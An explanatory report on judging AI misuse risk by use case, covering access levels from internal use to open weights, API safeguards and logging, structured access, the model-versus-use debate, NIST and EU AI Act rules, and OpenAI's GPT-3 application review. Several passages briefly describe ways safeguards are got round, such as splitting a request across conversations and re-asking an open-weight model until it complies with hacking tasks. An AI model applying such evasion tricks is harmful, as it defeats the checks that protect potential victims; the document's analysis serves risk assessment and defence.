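# Assessing AI misuse risk by use case: how access controls and deployment limits change what a model can be misused for

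## Models, deployments and the ways access is given

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of code. Many of the companies that train the most capable models keep control of the program and let people use it through a website or an interface for other software. They add filters and rules, decide who may sign up, and keep some record of what people do. A deployment is the model together with its users, its interface, its tools, and the rules, filters and monitoring around it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) uses the example of ChatGPT, which combined a language model with a content filter.

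A use case is a stated purpose, user group and setting for a model. Assessing misuse risk by use case means asking what harm people could deliberately do with the model under those conditions. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anyone who assessed only the underlying model would have had to give the same answer for both products, despite their different users and safeguards.

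Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as having a chatbot write an email that poses as the recipient's bank to get a password. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, separate misuse from mistakes, such as when an AI system running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. The two need different remedies because ordinary testing removes many mistakes, but a person with bad intentions will look for whatever the tests missed.

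A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of a deployment harder. Requiring chatbot users to log in is a simple example, because a provider can only ban users who have accounts. A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a forbidden category, much as a spam filter sorts incoming email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a user who wants to hot-wire a car but never asks how to do it. The user asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires have to touch in another, and neither question looks harmful on its own.

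### The path of a request

Suppose a small firm runs a biology tutoring app but has no model of its own. Its software sends students' questions to a provider through an API, an interface that lets software use a model that stays on the provider's computers, and then shows students the answers. Somebody can step in at several points between a student's question and the answer.

The student has an account with the tutoring firm, and the firm has one with the provider, so by default the provider sees only the paying firm and not the student. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for people who build on its API, advises them to make users register and log in, and adds that requiring a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. It also recommends, but does not require, sending a safety identifier with each request. This is a scrambled version of the student's username or email address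 that stays the same over time. The identifier lets OpenAI block one student, where it would otherwise have to block the firm's whole account and cut off every other student.

Before a request leaves the app, the firm can limit its length, replace the open text box with a menu, or wrap the student's words in a template. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a template for a mathematics chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The app would place the user's question after a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot refused to answer a question about a presidential election, in the hope that the model would continue in the same way. Because these templates pass through the API, the provider could notice if a firm that had promised a mathematics app made it more open-ended.

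The provider runs its own checks when the request arrives. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk level. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The provider can also set a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make, or how much text it can send or receive, in a given period.

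Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and they can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. Shah and colleagues describe removing a dangerous capability after training as technically elusive so far, and they warn that it may spoil too many good uses. A provider that runs the model on its own machines can also monitor the model's internal computations and written reasoning while it works.

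Many models can also call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only outputs a structured request. Other software carries out the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Who can refuse the request depends on where that software runs. Anthropic distinguishes server tools, which run on its side, from client tools, which run in the customer's application. If the tutoring app gave the model a client tool for ordering laboratory supplies, the provider could withhold the model's request for an order, as it could any other output. Once the request had been sent, only the firm's own code could stop the order.

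Both OpenAI and the firm can check or limit the answer before the student sees it. If the student may be breaking the rules, OpenAI sometimes delays the text while it runs further checks, and if a check fails, the student sees no text. The firm can cap the length of answers, have a person review them, or return only passages from material it has already vetted.

Finally, a log records requests and answers. It cannot stop the requests it records, but it is useful for catching misuse that no single request reveals, like the pair of questions about the car. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would retain all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days. It said the data would help it find attacks spread over many requests and identify harmless requests that its classifiers had stopped by mistake.

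### From internal use to open weights

The tutoring app depends on API access, which is one of several ways to provide access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* has a similar scale with an extra step for fine-tuning through an API, where customers train the model further on their own examples. The table draws on both scales. Its last row covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, so people can run and change these models without the provider's involvement.

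| Way of giving access | What outsiders can do | What the provider keeps | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Every control | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected partners | Send requests once the provider has approved them | Every control, including the choice of users | Certainty about who is at the keyboard |
| Hosted app | Type requests into the provider's own site or app | Interface, filters, bans, logs, withdrawal | The choice of users, if anyone may sign up |
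| API | Build their own products on the model | Filters, rate limits, bans, logs, withdrawal | The interface, and direct sight of the end user |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Retrain a version that stays with the provider | The API controls, plus checks on training data and on the result | Assurance that the model in use behaves like the one it tested |
| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and change the model anywhere | Choices made before release, and licence terms | Filters, rate limits, bans, logs, withdrawal |

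The rows are ordered by how much control the provider keeps, which only loosely matches how dangerous each kind of access is. A hosted app leaves the provider with more control than an API does, but it also reaches people who can't write code. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from accessibility and argues that an easy interface opens a model to malicious people with few computer skills. Its examples include simple apps built on image models, which people, including minors, have used to make sexual images of others without consent.

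Hardware costs, by contrast, keep some people from running open-weight models. By the same paper's estimate, the graphics chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000 in early 2025. But this cost is a poor substitute for a control, because the provider cannot raise it for a suspicious user, many users can rent the hardware, and small versions of DeepSeek's R1 model already ran on a personal computer.

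A provider can combine choosing its partners with other forms of access. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can revoke a partner's access, although partners may still share a screen or a password. Choosing partners gives the provider much less control when the model can be downloaded, because anyone who has a file can pass it on. Solaiman gives the example of Stability AI, which first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

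Fine-tuning through an API is a middle case, because customers can change how the model behaves without direct access to its parameters. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described such features as fundamentally at odds with the guardrails in the original model. Microsoft handles this with two checks on its Azure cloud service. It screens the customer's training data, and if it finds too much harmful content, the job fails with a message that names the categories. After training, it tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft can require both checks because the training happens on its own service.

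A developer that makes a model's weights downloadable loses nearly all of these controls at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, so a developer cannot apply them to every copy of a public model. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but users can often undo it easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers only had to ask again a few times. The developer also cannot recall the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual offenders, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

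So an open-weight developer has to do its safety work before release. It can offer the model through an API for a while, look for dangerous behaviour, and publish the weights only if it finds little. It can also filter the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. What developers publish makes it hard to tell how often they take such steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews the documentation of a set of open-weight models and finds no mention of staged deployment or of training models to resist tampering.

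Open models also limit what a provider can achieve by restricting a closed one. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed ones had made that April. If the gap holds, restricting a closed model's hacking ability gives defenders some months to prepare.

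### Structured access

Outsiders who have access to the model can use it without possessing it in every row of the table except the last. Shevlane named this way of deploying AI "structured access" in 2022. The provider controls how users interact with the system, both to prevent harmful use and to prevent users from getting round the limits by modifying the system or making their own version of it.

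Shevlane describes "use controls", which are software or procedural measures meant to prevent harmful use. A developer that does not want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis could strip medical text from the training data, which is a crude software control. Or it could leave the model as it is, vet its customers and turn away those who intend to diagnose patients, which is a procedural control. Procedures also let a provider make distinctions that would be very hard to build into a model. For GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, those it prohibited, such as spam, and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. A provider can enforce rules like these because it sees the traffic and can cut people off, and it can change the rules when it learns something new.

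These limits fail if the user can rebuild the system without them, so Shevlane adds controls on modification and reproduction. A user with the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had ruled out. A user with the training code and data can run the training again with different settings. Even someone with none of these can collect the model's answers in bulk and train an imitation on them, so quotas on requests also help prevent reproduction. For models that run on the user's own hardware, Shevlane lists protections such as weights that work only with a secret key or that stop working properly when altered, but calls the whole effort "an uphill struggle".

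Shevlane argues that a developer cannot allow only the good uses of a system by publishing some parts and holding back others. Microsoft researchers tried this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot produced nothing until users found substitute code online, and then they had the complete system.

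One objection to structured access is that it leaves a great deal of power with AI companies, which also have something to sell. Shevlane answers that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over what anyone else does with it, and that the people who gain most may be those who already have money, data or legal authority. That is a fair reply to the claim that openness is democratic, but it is less likely to satisfy readers who distrust the companies. For them, Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Four years later that was still largely a proposal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both Solaiman's scale and Shevlane's structured access as decisions that a developer makes about its own interface. It proposes instead that regulators run the access tiers, which are classes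 of users who get a defined set of capabilities after a defined level of verification.

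## Deciding whether to assess the model or its use

Engineers test a self-driving car for particular conditions, such as the road layout, speed limits and weather where it will drive, while developers of large language models do much of their safety testing without a particular application in mind. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the engineers' work "downstream" safety and the developers' work "upstream" safety. Misuse assessments divide in the same way. A model-level assessment measures what any user could get a model to do, while a use-level assessment covers one deployment, with its own users, tools and safeguards. An assessor with limited time and money has to decide which one to use for a given harm.

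### The case against relying on model tests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email gets someone to open a harmful file or webpage. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, and someone can ask a model to write the email without showing it the attachment. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails, including marketing emails.

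The phisher in this example doesn't need a jailbreak. The model does what its developer trained it to do, so making its refusals harder to evade would not help.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. They say information on creating pathogens is easy to find online, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A model might help with some of this work, but most of the questions it would be asked would be about synthetic biology in general. To be sure of never helping a bioterrorist, a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

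Narayanan and Kapoor's last example is disinformation. Even if a developer could train a model never to write anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Having to start from accurate text would not hinder the propagandist much. They cite social media research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

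Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still support red teaming, in which testers attack a model, but think it should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They consider it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would also prefer that outsiders lead this work, because developers have a reason not to search thoroughly. A developer that finds its model can automate hacking, and has no way to prevent it, must either withhold the model or admit to releasing a hacking tool.

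The essay allows a few exceptions to its general rule. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. The essay puts memorised copyrighted text in the same group. It originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but dropped that example after a reader objected. A model cannot tell whether the person pictured consented, so it can refuse the abusive requests only by refusing to make any intimate images, which means the general rule applies to them. The essay adds that many developers do refuse all requests for intimate images and that this is a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

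### Which harms show in the output

A developer can sensibly block a whole category of output even when the model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests in a category are harmful, that refusing one of them prevents harm *H* on average, and that refusing a harmless request forgoes a benefit *B*. Refusing the whole category is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. If one email request in 1,000 came from a phisher, refusing them all would make sense only if stopping that email were worth more than writing the other 999. It rarely would be, since a phisher can write the email by hand. Blocking intimate images is easier to justify, because the harm to each victim is severe and most products lose little by leaving them out.

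The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe agrees with much of it but holds that some safety measures make sense at the model level, while others belong in the wider system or the deployment. Deciding where each belongs takes skill, and blanket statements that exclude either level don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that red teaming and refusal training were not useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how many exceptions there are. The table sorts some common kinds of misuse by how much an assessor could tell from the output alone.

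| Misuse | What the output shows | What else the assessor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | The harm itself | Almost nothing, apart from rare lawful uses such as police work |
| Intimate images of a real adult | That the image is intimate | Whether the person consented |
| Phishing | An ordinary email | Who is sending it and where the link leads |
| Disinformation built from true stories | An accurate summary | How someone will frame and spread it |
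| An attack on a computer system | What the code does | Whether the system's owner agreed to a test |
| Help with a biological weapon | Occasionally a dangerous step, more often general biology | Who is asking, what else they have asked and what equipment they have |

The biological example also rests on a different argument from the phishing one. Every competent chatbot can write an email, so an assessor learns nothing by testing for that ability, but how much a model can help with laboratory work depends on how capable it is. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information was already online, they were describing what the models of early 2024 added. A more capable model could add more, even in the same context. They also criticise an OpenAI study that compared finding information with a language model to finding it on the internet, because they think what matters is whether AI can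 help someone acquire a laboratory, reagents and equipment. The criticism is fair, but finding that out would take a harder test of what the model can do, which is a reason to do some model-level work.

How much context a model has depends partly on the deployment. A chatbot asked only to write one email has very little. If the user also has it build a fake login page and send the messages through its tools, the email and the page are in the same conversation, where the model or a classifier might recognise the fraud. A careful phisher would use separate conversations for the two, so the extra context will mostly help to catch careless ones.

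A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control where or how the model is used. Its decision to publish therefore has to rest on an assessment of the model itself, covering every use the model could support, including after other people retrain it. O'Keefe's position is strongest here, because the downloaded copy lacks whatever the developer left out of the training data, at least until somebody trains it back in.

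Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if defences have to be outside the model anyway, open and closed release may not differ much in safety. That is plausible for phishing, since the recipient's email scanner works the same way in both cases. It is less plausible where a provider could have caught the misuse by monitoring accounts, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge is a notable advantage of closed models.

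They want people to compare the marginal risk of open and closed models separately for each type of misuse. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. According to a framework they helped write, open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. The vulnerability finding predates the AI Security Institute's 2026 hacking tests of open-weight models, so an assessor would have to redo the comparison before relying on it.

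### How institutions divide the work

In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, published a second draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Foundation models are general models trained on broad data, which other people can build products on. The draft accepts much of the argument about context. Its introduction says that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" but also depend on attackers' motives and resources, the applications that firms build, and society's defences. To cause serious harm, an attacker usually has to complete a chain of tasks. A model may help with only some of them, and controls on physical materials can matter more than anything the developer does.

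Even so, the guidelines are mainly for the companies that first develop the models. The institute's reasoning is that these companies know most about a model's design and abilities, and that early measures can reduce risk in many later products at once. It sets seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deployments.
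5. Reduce that risk before deploying.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation does all this.

The fourth objective concerns deployments, so even a developer that starts with the model has to consider how people will access it. The draft gives other organisations smaller roles. Cloud companies can protect the weights from theft, and app stores can set terms of service. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model can start from the developer's information and then manage the risks of its own deployment. This split is sensible for a business like the one behind the biology tutoring app, which knows its students but cannot test a model for help with weapons.

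The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) objected to the first draft, from July 2024, on this point. It asked the institute to distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from context-dependent ones, such as those of chatbots. The distinction is useful, but the examples don't illustrate it clearly, because the same general model could be used for both. The consultation on the second draft closed in March 2025, which is the latest step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*.

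The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for uses and models. The rules for uses rely mainly on a list of high-risk applications in Annex III, which according to the National Law Review includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The same model can therefore be part of a high-risk system in a recruitment product and fall outside the list in a travel app. Providers of some listed systems can avoid the high-risk label if they document that the system poses no significant risk of harm. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of uses that are high-risk and uses that are not. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) summarises them.

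The Act's high-risk list is a poor guide to deliberate misuse. As the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains, the requirements for listed systems deal with problems such as bias, poor accuracy, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by third parties. They mostly protect people from systems that work badly, such as a flawed hiring system. The list does not include email assistants, even ones that work well for phishers.

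The model track deals more directly with misuse. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose providers must address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents and cyberattacks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can add models below that threshold, and the provider of a model above it can try to show that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

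Training compute is easy to measure, but it doesn't indicate who will use a model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls compute a useful rule of thumb in some cases, but says that its precision is limited and its relationship to misuse risk is uncertain. A compute threshold is better for choosing which models to examine than for deciding how dangerous they are.

The two tracks also have different start dates. Obligations for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. For most of 2027, therefore, only the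 model obligations will be in force.

The same amendment added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. One covers child sexual abuse material, and the other realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not offer a system intended for making such material. It also may not offer a more general system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Someone who deploys a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

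These bans take into account the model, its safeguards and its use. The European Union says the bans should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. Where a system is meant for intimate images, its safeguards should include a way to collect and demonstrate the subject's consent. That provides information about consent that the model itself, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, doesn't have.

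AI companies' safety policies generally begin with the model. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks typically set capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them. The paper recommends matching each risk threshold with a threshold for safeguards. If a model gave too much help with a weapons task, for example, its filters and monitoring would have to reach a stated level of effectiveness, and the company would pause development or deployment until they did.

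The frameworks fell short of this. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks because they focused on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These scores are for written commitments, and companies may do more or less in practice. An assessor should not take a model's clearance under such a framework as evidence about fraud or intimate images, which may never have been part of the test. A capability threshold is also the same for 100 vetted users as for 100 million anonymous ones, so someone still has to account for the scale of the deployment.

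An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University objects to starting with a dangerous capability and tracing how it might lead to harm. It proposes starting with the harm and working back to all the places where someone could prevent it. The essay compares the usual approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had failed, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that organisations deploying AI assess the risks of their use cases but not systemic risks.

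That advice suits image-based sexual abuse, the essay's main case, where the harm is familiar and there are many places to intervene. It is harder to follow when a model can do something new. If no one has yet carried out a kind of attack, there are no victims or incidents to work back from, and a test of the model may be the only warning.

### Choosing the level

Assessors should make this choice separately for each harm, because a single deployment may need one kind of assessment for fraud and another for biology. They can begin by testing whether the model could contribute materially to the harm. They should run this test with the model's refusals removed and with any tools and retraining that a determined user could get.

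If a model can't contribute to a harm, a model-level assessment is enough for that harm, and the result covers every deployment within the conditions of the test. The result no longer holds once someone trains the model further or connects it to better tools. It also depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability, since a weak attempt can make an ability seem missing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns of the opposite error, in which cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic ones don't confirm.

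If the model can contribute to a misuse only through an ability that any similar model has, such as writing emails or summarising the news, a use-level assessment is enough. Another test of the model's prose would add nothing, so the assessor should look at who can sign up, how many messages each user can send, which tools the product includes and what defences the targets have.

Assessors should examine both the model and its use when an ability is dangerous and still uncommon, as with advanced hacking. Testing the model indicates how bad the misuse could be, and assessing its use covers who could reach the ability and what would stop them. Both assessments are also needed for child sexual abuse images, unless the model can't make them at all. An assessor should test how often attackers can get the model to produce such images, and then whether the deployment's filters catch them.

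A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights must base the decision on a model-level assessment and assume that the safeguards will be removed. A firm that later builds a product on the published model still needs a use-level assessment of that product. The firm can use that assessment to justify its own service, but it doesn't cover what other people do with the same weights.

Under this rule, the biology tutoring firm can skip model tests for phishing and check whether students can get the app to write emails and whether it has a tool that sends them. For biological weapons, the firm should ask the provider for its test results. If good tests showed no material ability, and the firm has added no tools that the tests left out, it can stop there. If the tests did show such ability, or if the provider won't share the results, the firm has to examine its own service, starting with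 whether it knows who its students are and whether the model can order laboratory supplies.

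## Describing a use case, its users and its misuse paths

Before the tutoring firm can examine its own service, it has to write down what the service is. "AI tutor for biology students" gives a purpose and a group of users, but an assessor couldn't tell from it whether someone could use the tutor to order chemicals or send a thousand emails. A usable description covers six things:

1. The purpose, stated narrowly enough that a reader could recognise a use outside it. "Answers questions on the school biology syllabus" passes this test and "helps students" doesn't.
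2. The users the firm wants and the users it will probably get, including anyone who can open a free trial or borrow a password.
3. The people who could be harmed. Many of them will never use the system, like the recipients of a phishing email.
4. What the system can do, including the tools, files and networks it can reach and whether customers can fine-tune it.
5. The expected volume, for a typical user and for the heaviest ones. Without this figure nobody can later say whether a busy account is suspicious.
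6. The defences that already exist outside the system, such as email filters, banks' checks on payments and laboratory suppliers' checks on customers.

### Published templates

Several published templates cover parts of this list. *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (2022) adapts a table that software engineers use to describe how people interact with a program. The adapted table's fields include the intended purpose, the user, the "target persons", the areas of application and the misuses. Hupont and colleagues published "use case cards" (2023) based on the same engineering method. A field for misuses is a useful prompt, but whoever fills in the template still has to identify them.

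*AI Cards* (2024) also documents particular uses of AI systems, with one version for people and another for software. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adds the question of why a solution without AI wouldn't be good enough, which came up in discussions with certification bodies. That question is also relevant to misuse. If a searchable set of prepared answers would serve the students just as well, the firm could avoid most misuse by offering that instead of a general model.

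*LITMUS* (2026) automates some of the work. It starts from a description of the use, picks relevant risks from a predefined list, and retrieves documents that support or fail to support each one. This makes the evidence easy to trace, but the list won't include misuses its makers didn't think of.

Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, described in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), is the most detailed of these templates for systems with tools. Khoo, Foo and Lee designed it for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or changing files. The framework records an agent's components (the model, instructions, tools and memory), its design (including access controls and monitoring) and its capabilities, meaning the actions it can take on its own. Khoo and colleagues prefer listing actions to listing tools because tool names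 can mislead. Several search tools do the same thing, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can allow many actions.

An organisation then scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to those above a threshold it chooses. In one hypothetical example, a research agent starts with 38 applicable risks. Ten remain after scoring, and 17 controls apply to them. In another, an agent that builds web apps starts with 48 risks and 25 remain, partly because the agent can do more and partly because the company is more cautious.

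The framework leaves out users who direct a working system towards harm. It covers agents that fail to work as intended, outsiders who trick an agent, and tools that malfunction. It lists fraud as a possible harm, but none of these categories covers a fraudster whose own agent works as intended. An assessor who uses the framework should add an entry for such users.

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

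OpenAI began collecting descriptions like these in 2020, when it first let outside developers build on GPT-3. It required a review before any application could go live. OpenAI asked whether it supported the proposed use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It considered an application open-ended if people could easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt.

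On the request form, OpenAI also asked about the terms of any free trial and the longest input and output the application allowed. Developers had to send a short video of the application handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. They typically heard back within two business days. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the developer jkane asked whether safety mattered more to the reviewers than originality. A staff member confirmed that it did, and said OpenAI tried to give feedback with refusals so that developers could change their products.

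According to *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers (Tingiris, 2021), reviewers decided each case individually. Narrow applications were the most likely to be approved. The handbook's sample app could answer questions only from a file of prepared answers, so Tingiris judged it "almost-always approvable" under the guidelines.

OpenAI prohibited harassment, spam, radicalisation, deliberate deception and astroturfing, which is faking grassroots support. It also rejected applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their own users. Developers couldn't let users believe that a person was writing the replies. A forum member quoted this rule to Harish in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tweet and Instagram generators. Shevlane says social media posts were judged case by case, so the policy seems to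 have changed. When OpenAI (2021) opened sign-up to everyone in supported countries that November, it kept the review. It prohibited adult content because its system couldn't reliably tell harmful from acceptable uses.

The best-known dispute was over Project December, a website where people could build their own chatbots on GPT-3. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) recounts that the site's creator, Jason Rohrer, asked OpenAI for more capacity after a newspaper article brought in new users. OpenAI then raised concerns that people could make racist or overtly sexual bots. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, it told Rohrer to remove the custom chatbots, filter sensitive topics and monitor conversations for toxic language. He refused, arguing that these were private conversations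 between consenting adults and an AI, and lost access to GPT-3.

In its review, OpenAI also had to deal with misuse it hadn't expected. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for purposes that included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study found that the caps had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think short posts might be the greater danger.

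OpenAI dropped pre-approval of applications in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers could launch without waiting for approval, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. A forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company as saying that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credited the change to better automated monitoring. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson said OpenAI also made the change because reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of applications. TechCrunch pointed out that automation would also let OpenAI take on more developers while it was under pressure to make a profit.

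A high approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. Developers could read the guidelines first, and some of those with bad ideas presumably either never applied or changed their product after feedback. OpenAI's argument for monitoring is stronger, because a reviewer sees an idea and a video the developer chose to record, while monitoring shows what people do with the finished product.

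OpenAI still reviews some uses case by case. Its *Usage policies* (2026) allow it to exempt a partner from certain bans after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. National security and law enforcement customers need approval, as does any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An ordinary app that uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval.

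### Listing misuse paths

A misuse path is the series of steps a particular kind of person could take, using the system, to reach a harmful goal. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a written description of this path a threat profile and recommends that it include the actor, the tasks that lead to the harm, how the model's abilities relate to each task, and the harm itself.

Suppose a fraudster wants to trick parents at a school that uses the biology tutor into sending money. The fraudster has to find the parents' email addresses, write a message that seems to come from the school, set up a payment page, send the messages, and move the money before a bank notices. The tutor could help write the message, and perhaps build the page if it will produce code. It can't send email or move money. It could supply the addresses only if the school has connected it to the school's contact list, and finding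 them is probably the hardest step for an outsider.

Next to each step, the assessor should note what the fraudster would use without the tutor. Anyone can write a short email, so help with that step changes little for a single message, though it could matter more for a thousand personalised ones. Help with a step that currently stops most people could matter a great deal, even if it is the only step the system can help with.

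Different actors usually need separate misuse paths. For example, the institute says a criminal organisation and a state might use automated searches for software vulnerabilities in different ways. It advises developers to draw on real cases, experts and evidence from similar models already in use, and to compare earlier predictions with what happened. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is a good reason to include ordinary misuses such as spam as well as more alarming ones.

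### Comparing each path with what already exists

How much a misuse path matters depends on what the same person could do without the system. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for judging this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wrote them for open-weight models, but an assessor can apply them to any deployment by changing what the deployment is compared with. They tried the steps on two misuses, automated searches for software vulnerabilities and altered intimate images made without consent, and reached opposite conclusions.

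The assessment begins with the threat, meaning the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. Those searching for vulnerabilities range from lone hackers to states. The people who make the images are mostly individuals or online groups, and their victims include people they know and public figures.

The next step is to establish the existing risk. Hackers already had free tools and "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. People who wanted intimate images had Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Neither misuse was new, so this step alone doesn't separate the two cases.

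The description then covers existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them. Victims of image abuse mostly depend on websites to remove the pictures. A nonprofit, Stop NCII, coordinates removals across several platforms.

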